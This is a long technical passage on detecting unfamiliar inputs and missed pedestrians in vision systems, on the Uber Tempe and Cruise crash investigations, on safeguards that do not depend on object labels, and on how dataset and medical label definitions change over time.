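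Lee and colleagues improved the method by making a tiny change to each input that raises its score and by combining distances from several layers. They tested it on a CIFAR-10 network, using pictures of house numbers as outliers. With 95% of the familiar pictures accepted, the softmax share caught 32% of the outliers, the plain distance caught 55%, and the distance with both improvements caught 96%. A team can also add a category, such as mannequins, without retraining the network, by computing the average features of mannequin pictures and updating the covariance matrix. However, the distance can separate mannequins from people only if the network's features differ for the two.

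### Training with sample outliers

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, change the training instead. They show the classifier a large, varied set of pictures that belong to none of its categories and teach it to spread its shares evenly over them. The total penalty has two parts:

penalty on familiar pictures = −log(share of the right label)

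penalty on outliers = λ × average of −log(share) over all labels

The number λ sets the weight of the outliers, and Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for pictures. Suppose a mannequin is among the outliers and the network gives it 93.6% for person, 4.7% for dog and 1.7% for car. The average in the second formula is then 2.40. If each label had a third, it would be 1.10, the minimum for three labels. With this penalty, the classifier can indicate that no label fits by giving all of them similar probabilities.

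Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks with example outliers, then tested them on outliers from different collections. They set the threshold to catch 95% of outliers and measured how many familiar pictures were wrongly flagged. Training with outliers lowered this false alarm rate from 34.9% to 9.5% for CIFAR-10, and from 62.7% to 38.5% for CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many categories. A network for reading house numbers, trained with ordinary photographs as its outliers, also became better at flagging emojis and letters.

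When Hendrycks and colleagues used pictures distorted with noise as outliers, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and was no better at detecting other kinds of outlier. Real, varied photographs worked well, but engineers still have to guess which unfamiliar objects will resemble their sample.

Liu and colleagues used sample outliers to train the energy score directly, penalizing the network when a familiar picture had too much energy or an outlier had too little. On CIFAR-10, the network then wrongly accepted 3.3% of outliers, compared with 8.5% after training with the softmax version.

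### Unfamiliar to the list of labels

With vision-language models such as CLIP, a detector needs neither training examples of the categories nor sample outliers. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, base their score on the similarities that CLIP computes between a picture and the labels:

score = largest value of e^(similarity ÷ τ) ÷ sum of e^(similarity ÷ τ) over all labels

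The temperature, τ, is set to 1. If a photograph has a similarity of 0.26 with "person" and 0.20 with "car", the score is 51.5%. If both similarities are 0.20, it is 50%. The difference is small, but the threshold only has to lie between the two scores.

Ming and colleagues explain why softmax helps here when it harms ordinary classifiers. CLIP tends to give an outlier roughly the same similarity with every label on the list, while a familiar picture scores clearly higher with one label, and softmax magnifies that lead. The method reached an average AUROC of 0.915 on the full set of 1,000 ImageNet categories. Longer lists make detection harder. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pictures, the detector wrongly accepted 0.3% of outliers when the list held ten ImageNet categories and 33% when it held 100.

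"Out-of-distribution" also has a different meaning for vision-language models such as CLIP. CLIP may well have trained on thousands of pictures of mannequins, so a mannequin may not be unfamiliar to it. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) therefore defines the task as finding pictures that fit none of the labels the user provided. By that definition, the detector should accept a pedestrian in fog and reject a mannequin in perfect light. The method targets new-class shift and does not directly warn that fog or a new scanner has made the answer less reliable. Medical models have the same difficulty when the list of labels is short. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) warns of "blind predictions" for images that fit none of the available categories.

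Some researchers extend the list with negative labels, which are words for things the user is not looking for. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, take a vast number of these from large text collections. A picture of a mannequin can then match a negative label instead of counting as a person by default. *NegAS* (2026) applies the idea to object detectors. A language model proposes words, and the method keeps those least similar to the real labels. If the only real label is "person", that rule would probably discard "mannequin" and "statue", the words most useful to a pedestrian detector.

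### Setting the threshold

Engineers rarely know which outliers a system will meet, so they usually set the threshold with familiar data alone. They might run 1,000 familiar pictures that were not used in training through the detector, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and place the threshold at the 51st score. The detector then accepts 950 of the pictures and rejects 50. Liu and colleagues and Ming and colleagues both choose thresholds this way. Engineers cannot set the share of outliers that gets through, and they learn it only by testing.

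Outliers are often rare, so a detector that rejects 5% of ordinary inputs can produce far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a system receives 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are outliers, and its detector catches 67% of outliers, as the energy score did on average in the CIFAR-10 test. It flags 67 outliers and 4,995 ordinary inputs, so a person reviewing them would look at about 75 ordinary inputs for every outlier. Lowering the threshold reduces this work but lets more outliers through. The 5% rate holds only while ordinary inputs resemble those the engineers used to set the threshold. After a change of scanner, the detector may reject far more patients whose scans the program could have read correctly.

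A system that declines to judge an input needs a fallback. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a person could examine the input, or that the system could continue with a more cautious policy. Hein and colleagues mention having a doctor check medical images and using redundant sensors in cars. A car can also make a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop, or ask a human operator for help.

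When a program should decline to judge depends on how bad each outcome is. If a wrong answer is 20 times as bad as having a radiologist read the scan, the program should hand over any scan for which its chance of error exceeds 5%. To follow that rule, engineers need a trustworthy estimate of the chance of error, which a softmax share does not provide.

### Two monitors for missed people

When an object detector misses a pedestrian, it produces no box, so an out-of-distribution detector has no score to examine. Researchers have therefore built monitors that look for other evidence of a missed person.

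*Preventing Errors in Person Detection* (2023) describes a monitor from the German research organisation Fraunhofer that checks a person detector against a second detector for body parts. The first detector draws boxes around whole people, and the second draws boxes around parts of the body. If a body-part box overlaps too little with every person box, the monitor reports a possible missed person. For example, when a pram hides most of a pedestrian, the person detector may find nothing while the body-part detector finds a head. If a person box contains no body part, the monitor reports a possible false detection.

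The researchers compared this design with a simpler monitor that used a second person detector as the check. They also trained one model to find people and body parts together. The table gives the share of images with at least one missed person that each monitor flagged. The images come from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs.

| Design of the person detector | Check by another person detector | Check by a body-part detector | One model for people and parts |
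|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 10% | 44% | 52% |
| YOLOX | 20% | 40% | 45% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 3% | 42% | 52% |

Body parts were clearly a better check than a second person detector, probably because two person detectors tend to miss the same people. Between 77% and 85% of the alerts from the separate body-part detector were correct. But even the best version gave no warning for nearly half of the images with a missed person.

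To test whether the monitor could also locate the missed people, the researchers subtracted the number of phantom body parts from the number of missed people it found. The result was up to nine times as high as with the simpler monitor, though the number of missed people did not fall ninefold.

The body-part check was poor at spotting false detections. With FCOS, the separate body-part detector led to alerts on 21% of the images with a false detection, and the combined model led to alerts on only 6%. Training one model on both people and body parts did reduce the number of images with false detections by up to 50%. The method requires someone to label body parts in the training pictures. A mannequin has a head, arms and legs, so the check is likely to confirm the mistake of detecting it as a person.

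*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) compares the person detector YOLOv8 with DINO, a model trained differently, on pictures without labels. An added network converts YOLOv8's internal features, combined with information from DINO, into a list of 64 numbers. It converts DINO's own description of the picture into a second list of the same length, and the monitor measures the cosine similarity between the two.

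Zimmermann and colleagues trained the added network on COCO photographs, leaving YOLOv8 and DINO unchanged. They labelled a photograph unsafe if YOLOv8 had missed at least one person and safe otherwise. Training raised the similarity between the two lists of 64 numbers for safe photographs and lowered it for unsafe ones. The monitor rejects any picture with a similarity below 0.843. Two random lists are almost never that similar, so the designers expect a warning by default when a strange input disrupts either list.

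YOLOv8 by itself found 64.3% of the 10,777 people in 2,693 test photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues then set the monitor to a 5% false positive rate, meaning it wrongly rejects 5% of safe photographs. In the photographs the monitor accepted, YOLOv8 had found 84.5% of the people.

The monitor raises the percentage by removing difficult photographs from the count, not by finding people YOLOv8 missed. YOLOv8 found about 6,930 people in total, and if all of them were in accepted photographs, those photographs would contain about 8,200 people. So at least 2,500 people, or 24% of the total, were in rejected photographs. The true number is higher if YOLOv8 also found some of the people in the rejected photographs, as it often would in a crowd.

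Zimmermann and colleagues also adapted three OOD detectors to the same task. Among the photographs these accepted, YOLOv8 had found between 65.1% and 65.5% of the people, hardly more than without any monitor. The comparison is uneven because the new monitor, unlike these three, had trained on examples of failures. A simpler model that used DINO's features and the same failure labels reached 69.1%. But the result also shows that rejecting unfamiliar inputs can leave some failures undetected, because an object detector can miss a small or half-hidden person in an ordinary photograph.

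The new monitor helped much less after a shift. On a set of cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and bad-weather photographs, it raised the average share of people found from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion claims 85% for new visual domains as well, which its own results contradict. In bad weather, the part of the test closest to driving, the share rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. On sketches, one of the ordinary OOD detectors reached 34.1%, against 29.5% for the new monitor.

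The design also has to run a second large model on each picture, which takes time that a moving car may not have. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest checking only some frames of a video. They acknowledge that the labels are coarse, because a photograph counts as equally unsafe whether one person in a crowd is missed or several are.

### The cost of declining too often

Supporters of this view argue that even an imperfect detector helps. Catching even half of the errors a program would otherwise make without warning is an improvement, and a person reads each rejected scan, as would have happened before the program existed. Rejected inputs also help people broaden the training data, because an OOD detector can find failures that would otherwise go unnoticed. How often it will do so is harder to establish, because these detectors have failed on some benchmarks and theorists have proved limits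 on what any of them can detect.

Frequent rejection also has drawbacks. Zimmermann and colleagues call alarm fatigue a key challenge for monitors of this kind, since people who receive many false alarms tend to stop taking them seriously. If the last 75 flagged scans turned out to be ordinary, a radiologist may only glance at the next one.

Rejections also affect some groups more than others. If a hospital program was trained only on adults' scans, a detector that works as intended will reject most children's scans. Those children are safer than if the program had guessed, but they don't benefit from it, and the hospital still needs enough radiologists to read their scans.

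The fallback can also be dangerous on the road. A radiologist can take an extra minute over a rejected scan, but a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers nearly 28 metres every second, and if it stops suddenly, the vehicle behind may hit it. If the monitor rejected pictures on the street as often as it did in the COCO test, pictures containing about a quarter of all the people, or more, would trigger the fallback, and a car that stopped each time would make little progress through a town.

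## The view that safety must not depend on the label

Many accident investigators and safety engineers start from the fact that a car can avoid hitting an object without identifying it. They expect software to mislabel things sometimes, however much data it learned from, and they judge a design by what the machine does when that happens. On this view, a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a bicycle should still brake, and a robot arm should stop for anything that comes within its reach.

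### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 72 km/h with a human operator behind the wheel. It had eight radars, ten cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's records to reconstruct the last few seconds before the crash in its *Vehicle Automation Report*.

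The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away. The software then gave her a series of labels, none of which was "pedestrian".

Uber's software used labels to predict where objects would go. It first labelled an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. The label determined the object's goal, which for a vehicle or a bicycle in a traffic lane was to continue along that lane. The software then predicted a path from the goal and the object's tracking history (its previously detected locations). The car took evasive action only if that path crossed its own.

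Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the tracking history and treated the object as new. Without earlier positions, it could not work out a speed or direction. The software also assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", so it predicted that the object would stay where it was and ignored it unless it was already directly in the car's path.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
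|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
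| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

A simplified example shows what the software lost each time the label changed. Suppose the lidar locates an object 6 metres to the left of the car's path and, half a second later, 5.3 metres to the left. The object is moving towards the path at 1.4 metres per second and will reach it in just under four seconds. If the car will get there at the same time, it should slow down, whatever the object is. But if the label changes between the two measurements and the software discards the first, it has only one position and cannot calculate the object's motion, so an object 5.3 metres to the side looks harmless. A post on a system-safety mailing list, *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, points out that this design did not allow for a rule that would make the car react to anything on a collision course, regardless of its label.

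A steady label would not necessarily have saved Herzberg. When the software kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" long enough to build a history, it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. A steady "pedestrian" label would probably have worked better, because the software could then have predicted her path from her observed speed. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the system could not label anyone a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) says instead that the system could identify such people but did not predict that they would cross the road there.

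Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and their operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing outside crosswalks, so the situation was familiar to the company. More driving would not have helped without a change to how the software predicted paths.

### One second without braking

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), about 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, or braking that increased by more than 5 m/s² each second. In an emergency, a feature called action suppression delayed the planned braking for one second, during which the software could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over.

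If the danger remained, the car would brake hard only when braking within Uber's limits would prevent the crash. Otherwise, it would sound a warning and begin to slow gradually. It would not brake hard just to lessen the impact. The car hit Herzberg at about 63 km/h.

The recorded speeds indicate that the car was about 22 metres from her when the emergency began. To stop in that distance, it would have had to brake at 8.4 m/s² immediately, so even without the delay it could not have stopped within Uber's limit of 7 m/s². Braking at once, with the force building up by 5 m/s² each second, would still have reduced the impact speed to about 56 km/h. Uber later raised the rate of build-up to 20 m/s² each second, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 37 km/h with the same maximum braking.

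The seconds lost to relabelling therefore mattered more than the one-second suppression delay. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away and could have stopped with steady braking of 2.7 m/s², well below the emergency limit.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, not the software, as the probable cause. She had been streaming a video on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB also listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators as contributing factors. It expects a system under development to make recognition errors, and concluded that the danger they pose depends on the other layers of protection.

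One of those layers was the Volvo's own emergency braking, which could respond to pedestrians and cyclists. Uber switched it off during automated driving because the Volvo's radars used the same frequencies as Uber's, and because the brakes had no way to rank commands from two systems.

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with a different design. The software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber removed the one-second suppression and let the car brake hard to reduce the force of a crash it could not avoid. It also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

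Uber then ran the crash data through the new software in a simulation. The company reported that the software labelled Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before it. This suggests that the changes would have saved her. But because the software labelled her correctly, the simulation does not show how well the car would have responded to a wrong label.

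### A robotaxi that ignored the label

Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors, had made one part of its software independent of labels. After a collision, the software treated any object as a pedestrian, even one it could not classify, unless it was a motor vehicle or another large object. An accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 showed that this did not ensure safety.

A human driver in a Nissan hit a woman on a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate and filed Exponent's analysis with California regulators (Cruise, 2024). The Cruise car had correctly labelled the woman as a pedestrian and tracked her until shortly after the Nissan hit her. She landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her, the last moment when braking could have prevented contact. The car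 began to brake 0.25 seconds before contact and hit her at about 30 km/h. Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too.

The car stopped, then moved off again with the woman underneath it, dragging her about 6 metres and reaching 12 km/h. The software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, partly because it had recorded her position incorrectly. After a side impact, the car was supposed to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in that lane, but an error in the map kept the software from recognising this.

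The sensors briefly detected the woman's legs under the car, but the software neither classified nor tracked them. A fault check on the wheels stopped the car after finding that one was turning at a different speed from the others. Without the check, the software could have moved the car up to 30 metres, according to Luu, who summarised the investigation that Cruise commissioned. Any protection the check gave the woman did not depend on recognising that anyone was there.

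Exponent found that the software's unstable labelling of the woman around the time of the collision did not contribute to the dragging, because the software would have responded to any small object in the same way. Her safety depended instead on how the software classified the type of collision. Engineers who make a decision independent of object labels therefore also have to look for other classifications that it depends on. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have realised that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating.

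Exponent did not name a single root cause for the whole accident and lacked the time to evaluate all of the software, and Cruise published Exponent's report with parts redacted. But Cruise accepted the main finding. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 copies of the software and describes an update that would have kept the car stationary after the collision. The company estimated that a similar failure, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once in every 16 million to 160 million kilometres.

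### A robot and a box of peppers

A third case is often cited as a robot misidentifying a person as an object, although the evidence for this is much weaker. On 7 November 2023, an industrial robot crushed a robotics company worker in his forties at a vegetable-packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. Global News (2023) reported that the robot moved boxes of peppers from a conveyor belt onto pallets, and that the man was testing a sensor on its arm. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident*, the gripper compressed his face and chest.

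That headline presents the mistake as a fact. The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023) reported more cautiously that the robot "apparently failed to differentiate" the man from the boxes it was handling. The Daily Herald's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* reported that, a day later, police said early evidence pointed to human error more than to a problem with the machine. They were still investigating whether the robot was defective or poorly designed.

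These early accounts establish that the robot gripped and killed a man who was working on its sensor, but not that it had software for telling people from boxes. A simple packing robot can work without such software, because a sensor that detects something at the pick-up point is enough to trigger the gripper. If this robot worked that way, it did not misclassify the man, and better training data would not have helped him. Whether or not it had such software, a switch that cut power to the arm whenever somebody entered its working area could have protected him, provided he could do his inspection with the power off.

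### Safeguards that need no label, or need it less

The most direct safeguard is to stop for any solid object in the way. A lidar can measure that something occupies a space without software that says what it is. The car then needs to know whether it can stop before it gets there:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

With a reaction time of half a second and braking of 7 m/s², a car needs about 39 metres to stop from 72 km/h and about 14 metres from 40 km/h. Uber's software avoided unknown objects that were already in the car's path. At 72 km/h, such a rule takes effect too late for someone still walking towards the path, so it has to be based on an object's movement as well as its position.

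Another safeguard is a second system that does not share the first one's faults. Volvo simulated how its own emergency braking would have responded in Tempe, with 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and direction. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, ran a physical test with the same model of car and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The NTSB reports that the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

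Volvo's system also has to recognise a pedestrian or cyclist, so it does not remove the dependence on labels. Tests on dummies in different clothing are needed to show how far its recognition extends. The system helps because it is unlikely to make exactly the same mistakes as Uber's software, and it helps more when the two systems' mistakes are more independent. If each system misses 2% of people and their misses are unrelated, both miss 0.04% of people. If half of each system's misses have a common cause, such as darkness, both miss at least 1%, or at least 25 times as many.

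Factories usually protect people with cages, low speeds, and light barriers that stop a machine when anything interrupts a beam. Engineers can also set a minimum distance between a person and a moving robot. In simplified form, this is the distance the person and the robot can each move while the robot detects the person and stops, plus a margin. If that takes half a second, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres. If the arm moves towards them at 1 metre per second for the first 0.2 seconds and then slows steadily to a stop, it adds another 0.35 metres. The system therefore has to trigger a stop when anyone comes within 1.15 metres plus the margin. The sensor only has to detect that something is that close.

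However, these measures slow production. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues at Fraunhofer describe this problem in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*. They want a robot arm to stop for people but keep working when a driverless transport vehicle passes. Safety then depends on the label again, because the arm will keep working if the software mistakes a worker for a vehicle.

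Kurzidem and colleagues tested their software on a deliberately difficult set of 2,520 pictures, and it missed 1,897 of 7,532 marked people, or about 25%. In one hard case, the box a worker was carrying hid most of his body. The researchers wanted fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. They calculated that combining nine pictures in a row would achieve this, because 0.25 to the ninth power is about 0.000004. They warn that this holds only if the errors in the nine pictures are unrelated. In practice the errors would often be related, since a box that hides a worker in one picture probably still hides him in the next.

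The calculation also compares the chance of missing a person in all nine pictures of a group with a limit per hour. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 4,000 groups of nine in an hour. If a person is in view throughout, the expected number of groups that miss them entirely is about 0.016 an hour, which is more than a thousand times the limit even if the errors are unrelated.

The design includes a safeguard that does not rely on machine learning. Three cameras film the arm from different angles, and a conventional program checks their images for movement. It can detect a worker whom the person detector misses because of an unusual pose or a protective suit, much as the body-part monitor described earlier can find people whom its main detector misses. But transport vehicles also move, so if any movement stopped the arm, the factory would lose the extra production expected from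 using AI.

Another remedy is to limit where and when a machine operates. Engineers call the permitted conditions its operational design domain. Uber's software let its cars drive themselves only on routes the company had already mapped. The cars were also meant to avoid heavy rain and snow, but Uber left that to the operator. The permitted conditions included city streets at night at up to 72 km/h. People cross such streets away from crosswalks, but the software was not designed to expect this. When Uber resumed testing, it limited its cars to a loop of about 1.6 km in Pittsburgh and a top speed of 40 km/h.

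A well-chosen domain reduces the number of strange situations a machine meets and gives it more time to respond to them. Kurzidem and colleagues list the limits of a domain one at a time, including the lighting and how fast people walk and move their arms, and revise the list when tests reveal something they left out. The list cannot guarantee that no unexpected objects will appear, so a machine still needs a safe response to them.

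### The problem of false alarms

A car that brakes for anything will sometimes brake for steam, a reflection or a plastic bag. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced action suppression because its software sometimes detected hazards that did not exist, and it wanted to prevent unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

Even a very low error rate can produce many false alarms. A car that checks for emergencies ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million is wrong, the car will brake hard for no reason about once every 28 hours. If a real emergency arises once in 500 hours, there will be about 18 false ones for each real one.

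Needless braking can also injure people. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's self-driving cars had 37 other crashes and incidents, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of those followed unnecessary braking. Cruise's pullover manoeuvre had a similar justification, since a car that stays in a traffic lane after a minor collision can cause another.

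Requiring two sensors to agree reduces false alarms but increases the number of missed people. Suppose each sensor misses 2% of people, gives a false alarm on 0.1% of checks, and errs independently of the other.

| When the car brakes | People missed | False alarms per million checks |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone detects something | 2% | 1,000 |
| Either of two sensors detects something | 0.04% | about 2,000 |
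| Both sensors detect something | about 4% | 1 |

Safety engineers can reply that a car usually has options between full braking and none. A car that tracks unknown objects can slow slightly while it gathers more evidence. In Tempe, the car could have braked gently at 74 metres, then harder if Herzberg kept coming. If the object had been harmless, the car would have lost a few seconds, and a driver behind would have had time to react. Earlier and milder responses make false alarms less harmful, so engineers can accept more of them.

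The NTSB said that a brief delay might be technically reasonable, because false alarms are expected in a system under development. But it criticized Uber for combining the delay with a system that would not brake hard when a crash was unavoidable, and for also switching off Volvo's braking. Preventing a crash or reducing its severity then depended on an operator who was not watching the road.

Uber's later testing somewhat supports the engineers' reply. The company told the NTSB that removing the suppression, along with its other changes, had not increased hard braking for false emergencies. But this was the company's own statement, and it applied only to speeds of up to 40 km/h. At that speed, a car needs roughly a third of the stopping distance it needs at 72 km/h, so the software can wait longer before braking hard. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often the same car would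 brake without cause on a faster road.

Even with careful tracking and gradual braking, a car would still depend on labels to some extent. It should not make an emergency stop on a fast road for a drifting plastic bag, so it has to distinguish the bag from something solid. Engineers can require much stronger evidence for a label that allows the car to continue than for one that makes it slow down. This reduces the danger from a wrong label, but a person is still at risk if the software confidently mistakes them for a plastic bag.

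## The view that "person" and "healthy" are human decisions that change

A car that brakes for most obstacles still needs labels for some of its decisions, and people chose those labels. On this view, part of the trouble with automatic recognition comes from the categories themselves. Somebody decided whether a statue counts as a person in a set of training pictures, and a committee of doctors decided what blood pressure counts as an illness. Others may decide differently, and the same people may change their minds, but a trained model keeps applying the old decision.

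In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), the sociologists Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star argue that people who use a classification every day stop noticing the choices behind it. Their examples range from the international list of diseases to the racial categories of apartheid South Africa. Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen made a similar criticism of training data in *Excavating AI* (2019). ImageNet, the picture collection used in many of the experiments described above, had labels for people such as "kleptomaniac", even though a photograph can't show whether someone is a kleptomaniac.

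*Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019) reviews ImageNet's 2,832 categories of people and concludes that at most 158, about 6%, should remain, because the rest are inappropriate for recognising people by sight. The 1,000 categories that researchers most often use include only three kinds of person: bridegroom, ballplayer and scuba diver. A standard ImageNet classifier therefore has no label for an ordinary pedestrian and must give another answer, perhaps an item of clothing. Companies also edit their lists of labels, as Google did when it removed "gorilla" from Google Photos.

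### What counts as a person in the training pictures

Pedestrian detectors learn from pictures in which annotators have drawn a box around each person, so annotators need rules for things that only look like people. *CityPersons* (Zhang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017) labelled about 35,000 people in 5,000 street scenes from 27 cities. Its annotators also searched each picture for "fake humans", such as "people on posters, statue, mannequin, people's reflection in mirror or window". They marked these as ignore regions, which the scoring program leaves out, so a detector that draws a box around a mannequin there is not counted as making a mistake.

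Annotators for Open Images, a collection of 9.2 million pictures, followed a different rule. They drew a box around a statue as they would around any other object, then ticked an attribute called "Depiction". *The Open Images Dataset V4* (Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues, 2018) defines this as "a depiction such as a cartoon, drawing, or statue" and describes two busts in a sample picture as depictions of people. About 5% of the boxes in the training set have this mark, roughly 800,000 across all kinds of object.

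| What the picture shows | Open Images | CityPersons |
|---|---|---|
| Statue of a person | A box, marked as a depiction | Ignore region |
| Person on a poster | A box, marked as a depiction, if it is a drawing or cartoon; the definition does not mention photographs | Ignore region |
| Mannequin | The definition does not mention it | Ignore region |
| Reflection of a person | The definition does not mention it | Ignore region |

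Suppose a detector draws two boxes labelled "person" on a picture of a pedestrian walking past a statue, one around each. Under the CityPersons rule, the detector has one correct box and no mistakes. An engineer who uses Open Images and ignores the depiction mark would count two correct boxes, while one who uses the mark to exclude statues would count one correct box and one false detection. The detector's output is the same in each case, but the share of counted boxes that are correct is 100% by the first two methods and 50% by the third.

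These rules also affect what a detector learns. When Zhang and colleagues trained their detectors, they avoided taking examples of background from ignore regions. A mannequin in a shop window was therefore left out of both the person and the background examples, so the detectors were not trained to tell mannequins from people.

CityPersons leaves such regions out for a practical reason. On an older collection of street scenes, treating doubtful areas as background had confused the detector, and excluding them cut its average miss rate from 12.7% to 11.4%. But those areas contained crowds in which individuals could not be told apart, or shapes that might have been people. An annotator who marks a mannequin as a fake human has no such doubt. CityPersons excludes both, so the detector cannot learn from the distinction the annotators made.

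The score also excludes some real people. The main CityPersons test counts pedestrians who are at least 50 pixels tall and no more than 35% hidden. It leaves out cyclists, sitting people and people in unusual postures, such as stretching, so a detector can miss everyone sitting at a bus stop without lowering its score. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) lists wheelchairs as vehicles, along with bicycles and scooters, so a wheelchair user counts as a rider, not a pedestrian. If a team reports results for pedestrians only, its figures leave out wheelchair users.

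The best rule depends on what the software is for. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of road-safety research, criticises labels that mark "fake person instances" as distant groups of people. Its examples include reflections on cars, figures on posters and passengers visible through bus windows. The passengers are real people, but a car's automatic braking system does not need boxes around them to avoid pedestrians, while a rescue drone searching a crashed bus would need them. *WiderPerson* (2019), another pedestrian collection, marks posters, reflections, mannequins and statues as fake humans, but its listed examples do not include passengers.

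Annotators can also interpret the same ordinary word differently. When Kuznetsova and colleagues asked people to draw a box around a human hand, annotators in some parts of the world included the whole arm. The team then drew correct boxes on two examples for each of its 600 categories and showed them to the annotators before each session. Shared examples make the labels consistent, but someone has to choose them, and a glove designer might choose differently from a designer of safety barriers.

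### When doctors redefine an illness

Doctors revise the official definitions of illnesses more often than people change the meaning of "person". Each of these three revisions is a concept shift, in which the correct label for the same input changes.

| Condition | Earlier rule | Later rule | A patient whose label changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure, United States, 2017 | At least 140 when the heart beats or 90 between beats | At least 130 or 80 | A reading of 134/78 now counts as high |
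| Sepsis, 2016 | Suspected infection and at least two of four signs, including fever and a fast pulse | Suspected infection and a rise of at least two points on SOFA, a score of organ failure | A flu patient with a temperature of 38.6 °C, a pulse of 104 and no organ failure no longer has sepsis |
| Chronic kidney disease, United States, 2021 | Kidney function estimated with a higher result for Black patients | The same estimate for all races | A Black man whose estimate falls from 63 to 58 now counts as ill |

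The kidney example shows how a label can change while every measurement stays the same. Healthy kidneys remove a waste product called creatinine from the blood, so doctors use its concentration to estimate how much blood the kidneys filter each minute. If the estimate stays below 60 for at least three months, the patient has chronic kidney disease. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, the older equation, from 2009, was

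estimate = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if the patient is Black

In 2021, a task force of US kidney specialists recommended a new equation, which makes no reference to race:

estimate = 142 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

For a Black man aged 60 with a creatinine level of 1.4 and no other sign of kidney damage, the old equation gives a result of 63, which is above the limit, and the new one gives 58. If his creatinine stays at that level, the new equation reclassifies him from healthy to ill without any change in his kidneys. A white man of the same age with the same creatinine level already counted as ill under the old equation, which gave him 54, and the new one also gives him 58. For a man with one Black and one white parent, the old equation could give 63 or 54, depending on which box somebody ticked on a form.

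Suppose a hospital trained a program in 2019 to detect kidney disease in photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Its training labels came from the old equation, and it gives this patient a 5% chance of disease. That estimate is good under the old definition but wrong under the new one, even though his blood, the photograph and the program are the same as before. Engineers would find no fault in the camera or the code, because the program still does what they trained it to do. Monitoring the inputs for drift would not reveal the problem either, because the inputs have not changed.

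More data would not help if the labels came from the same period. With a million more photographs from before 2021, the program would reproduce the old equation more accurately, including its adjustment for race. The hospital has to change the labels. If it kept each patient's creatinine and age, a computer can recalculate every estimate in seconds. If it recorded only "kidney disease: no", staff have to find the original blood results or test the patients again.

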